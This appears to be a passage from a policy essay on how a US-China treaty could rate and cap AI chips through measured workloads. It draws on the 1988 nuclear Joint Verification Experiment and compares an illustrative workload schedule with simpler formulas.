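The easiest remedy for under-reporting is to count the best result from any source, including scientific papers, advertisements and the rival's own tests. This exposes no new secrets, but it would discourage companies from publishing. Under this rule, Huawei's CloudMatrix384 paper would have cut China's allowance against 100,000 H100s, as set by the earlier 60% estimate, by about 55,000 chips, so the Chinese government would have had good reason to block its publication. The rule would work best for results published before negotiations began, but those would soon be out of date.

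Letting the rival's engineers tune the code is a stronger remedy, because they want the chip to run fast. If B has a rating of 0.62 and an allowance of 160,000 chips, and A's engineers speed it up by 20%, the allowance falls to 134,000. The owner's total computing power stays the same if it keeps the new code. If the owner had found the same improvement after the test, its computing power would have exceeded the cap by 20%.

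Tuning exposes secrets on both sides, because the owner has to explain its chip's instructions and memory system, and the visiting engineers' code reveals their own methods. The remedy would also work better on American chips than on Chinese ones. Chinese engineers have used Nvidia's chips for years, while few Americans are likely to have worked with Ascend. American engineers might therefore miss much of what an Ascend chip can do, which would leave its rating too low. Exchanging settings instead, as MLPerf entrants do with hyperparameters, reveals fewer secrets but also uncovers less of each chip's performance.

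A joint laboratory staffed by both countries could test sample chips. Inspectors would have to pick the samples from working machines, since an owner could otherwise submit its weakest variant. The testing would expose the hardware, including clues about who made it, and the Chinese centre behind LineShine chose not to disclose its manufacturer.

The United States would also have to let Chinese engineers work with chips that it tries to keep from them. In November 2026 it tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips even in data centres abroad, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). Inspectors can't judge how well a network of 384 chips works from a few samples, so they would have to test large systems on site.

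Of the three remedies, letting the rival's engineers do the tuning on the owner's premises seems the most useful, because it avoids shipping chips abroad and works for large clusters. None of the three can prove that the owner has no faster software, so the penalty for a missing or invalid result would still have to be a paper rating.

### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union once let each other measure the size of their nuclear tests, which were more secret than AI chips are. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited each test to 150 kilotons. Each side had an interest in making its own explosions look small, just as a state under a cap would want its chips to look slow.

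At first they intended to rely mainly on seismic measurements, which estimate the size of an explosion from waves in the ground. The estimate depends on the rock the waves pass through. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska that a formula calibrated in Nevada put at 300 kilotons. US analysts corrected for the difference between the Nevada and Soviet sites, but by only about half as much as the data suggested. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Test code developed on Nvidia's chips could cause a similar error on Huawei's, but in the opposite direction, making them look weaker than they are.

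The Reagan administration wanted to use another method, CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the rate at which it shortens indicates the size of the explosion. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to compare the methods on two explosions, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan.

*Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb 1988) describes the terms, which filled 105 pages. Each side could use both methods on both explosions. Each side also provided data on five of its earlier tests to help calibrate the other's seismic estimates. The Soviet Union had first suggested that each country supply the bomb for the other's site, because the visitors would then know its yield from its design. The parties dropped that idea and agreed to treat the reading from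 a cable in the bomb's own shaft as the correct yield.

For AI chips, each side could bring its own server, whose speed it already knew, and run it next to the host's machines to check whether the test program worked properly.

The preparations required unusual access. Twenty experts from each country visited the other's test site in January 1988. Soviet engineers could not drill holes as precisely as the Americans wanted, so the United States flew in its own rig and crew. The Los Angeles Times article *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* put the cost of the Nevada explosion at $25 million, which was not much for a nuclear test and is far less than the price of 100,000 AI chips.

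The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August. CORRTEX, the American method, measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the United States over the treaty's limit. Soviet seismic readings gave 140 kilotons, the planned size, and Lamb reports that US seismic data also pointed to about 140. If that was correct and CORRTEX was as accurate as the State Department claimed, the chance of two readings that high was about one in 300.

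The result did not change the American position. After the second explosion, in September, the White House said the experiments had demonstrated the effectiveness of CORRTEX, "our preferred method" (Reagan Library, 1988). Testing two sets of AI workloads together might likewise persuade neither government to give up its own.

The experiment still helped to end the dispute. *Joint Verification Experiment*, an online history of cooperation between US and Russian weapons laboratories, credits it with making ratification possible in 1990. Under the final protocol, the visiting side could use either method or both for tests with a planned size above 50 kilotons.

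Van der Vink and Paine are less generous about American motives, arguing that officials who opposed a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty of seismic methods to delay one. Both men had a stake in the question because they worked for organisations that had helped set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union. But the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX. Opponents of a cap on AI chips could similarly use differences between workload results to delay one.

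Van der Vink and Paine also show how far averaging helps. If n independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of K, their combined result is accurate to within

K^(1/√n)

Combining two independent methods that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 gives an estimate uncertain by a factor of 1.6, and combining three gives 1.5. Averaging several workloads would reduce random errors in a chip's rating in the same way. It would not remove an error that all the tests share, such as one caused by slow software that the chip's owner supplied.

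The protocol's most useful idea for AI chips is its way of protecting the host's secrets. A bomb's electromagnetic pulse reveals details of its design, so the host feared what the visitors' instruments might record. The visitors had to deliver two identical sets of their main instruments. The host chose one set for the measurement and could inspect the other for up to 30 days without the visitors present. For the sensing cables, the host first mixed the pieces from both sets and divided them again at random. Inspectors of AI chips could bring their test servers and power meters in pairs under the same rule. The host could then check that the equipment recorded only speeds, and the inspectors could trust the set that the host had not opened.

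The treaty also let the visiting side demand a "reference test". If the host planned an explosion with an unusual layout, the visitors could require another with a standard layout and compare the two. A treaty on AI chips could similarly let inspectors demand a run of a standard workload on any new chip variant.

The test ban is an imperfect precedent in one important respect, because an exchange rate has to be the same for both sides. The ban set a fixed limit for each explosion, so each side could measure the other's tests with its own method. With an exchange rate, separate methods would produce different limits. If A's owner rated B chips on memory-bound work and B's owner rated them on peak performance, A's owner would allow 83,000 B chips and B's owner would allow 250,000.

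### An illustrative schedule

The following schedule is only an illustration, and no one has proposed it. It uses one Chinese and one American open-weight model. The ratings for chips A and B come from the roofline model and assume that pretraining and prefill are fully compute-bound.

| Workload | Model | Settings | Weight | Worth of one B, in A chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | DeepSeek-V3 | 4,096-token sequences, batches of 15,360, 1,024 chips, until the validation error falls to 3.6 | 40% | 0.40 |
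| Generating answers for reinforcement learning | Llama 3 70B | 4,000-token requests, 8 chips, no latency limit | 20% | 0.81 |
| Prefill | Llama 3 70B | 4,000-token prompts, 8 chips, no cached tokens | 10% | 0.40 |
| Decode for short conversations | Llama 3 70B | 4,000-token requests, 8 chips, at least 65 tokens per second per user | 15% | 1.00 |
| Decode for long sessions | Llama 3 70B | 128,000-token requests, 8 chips, at least 25 tokens per second per user | 15% | 1.20 |

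Five further rules would apply to every test:

- Testers may use any number format that lowers a model's score on an agreed set of questions by at most one percentage point.
- For inference, they try batch sizes from 8 to 1,024 and count the fastest valid run.
- The rival's engineers have three months to tune the code.
- A chip without a valid result gets its peak rating for that workload.
- The parties repeat the tests every year and replace the models every second year.

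Under the weighted geometric mean, one B chip is worth 0.62 of an A chip, so the owner of the B chips may hold about 160,000 if its rival holds 100,000 A chips. Moving ten percentage points of weight from pretraining to long sessions would cut that allowance to 144,000.

### Simpler alternatives

| Method | Worth of one B, in A chips | B chips allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative schedule | 0.62 | 160,000 |
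| Peak performance | 0.40 | 250,000 |
| Geometric mean of peak and bandwidth ratios | 0.69 | 144,000 |
| Separate rate for training | 0.51 | 198,000 |
| Separate rate for inference | 0.85 | 117,000 |
| Range of 10% either side of the schedule's rate | 0.56 to 0.69 | 146,000 to 178,000 |

Peak performance is easier to check than any test, but in this example it gives a rate 36% below the schedule's. Among real chips, 100,000 B200s equal about 560,000 of Huawei's 950DTs by peak FP8 performance, but only 315,000 to 335,000 by DeepSeek's decode results at equal speed per user. On present evidence, American negotiators should prefer measured tests and Chinese negotiators should prefer a peak formula.

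A formula that also includes memory bandwidth comes within about 11% of the schedule without any tests. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because the schedule's ratings come from a model that uses only peak performance and bandwidth, while real systems also depend on their networks and software. Such a formula would still be a sensible starting point, and the parties could use measured tests to correct it where the results differ widely from it.

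Separate rates for training and inference describe the chips more accurately, but the same chips can do both. If B's owner declared all its chips as training chips, it could hold 198,000 of them, which would equal 168,000 A chips if used for inference. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor what every chip was doing. A treaty that restricts only training and already requires such monitoring would need only a training rate.

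A range shows the uncertainty, but under a cap its generous end would in effect become the limit, because B's owner could build up to that end, 178,000 chips, without breaking the treaty. In the nuclear case, the uncertainty lay in measuring each explosion, and Van der Vink and Paine point out that a country planning to cheat could not count on a random error in its favour. The owner of the B chips, however, would know the permitted range in advance. Ranges are better suited to public comparisons of computing power, where nobody's allowance depends on them.

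How precise the rate has to be depends on what else inspectors might miss. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably find AI facilities with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. With active concealment, facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 might escape detection. The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But if the figure is roughly right, a 10% error in a rate that governs 100,000 chips is about as large as a facility that inspectors could overlook.

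MLPerf's reviewers may waive errors that change performance by less than 2% in total. A treaty could adopt a similar rule so that the rivals don't argue for months over one or two percent. The waiver should apply only to honest mistakes, since an owner could otherwise use deliberate errors to gain 2,000 chips per 100,000.

### Proposals so far

No government appears to have publicly proposed an exchange rate based on reference workloads. Researchers' proposals use simpler units. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international agreements on AI. Four specify thresholds, and all four limit the total operations in a training run. Three of these also limit hardware, measured in operations per second or in H100s. One would prohibit systems faster than 10^20 operations per second, and another would set the limit at 10^19. The comparison gives no number format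 for these limits, although the format changes how many chips they allow. 10^20 operations per second correspond to about 101,000 H100s in FP16 and half as many in FP8.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but not, as far as is publicly known, about how to convert between their chips. Neither of the two agreements described here requires anyone to count chips. In September 2026 the two countries agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of advanced AI and on a channel for reporting incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

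The nearest official measures are American export rules. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration abandoned that May, set many countries' quotas in total TPP. The January 2026 rule on sales to China also uses TPP. Both rules are unilateral and rely on peak ratings.
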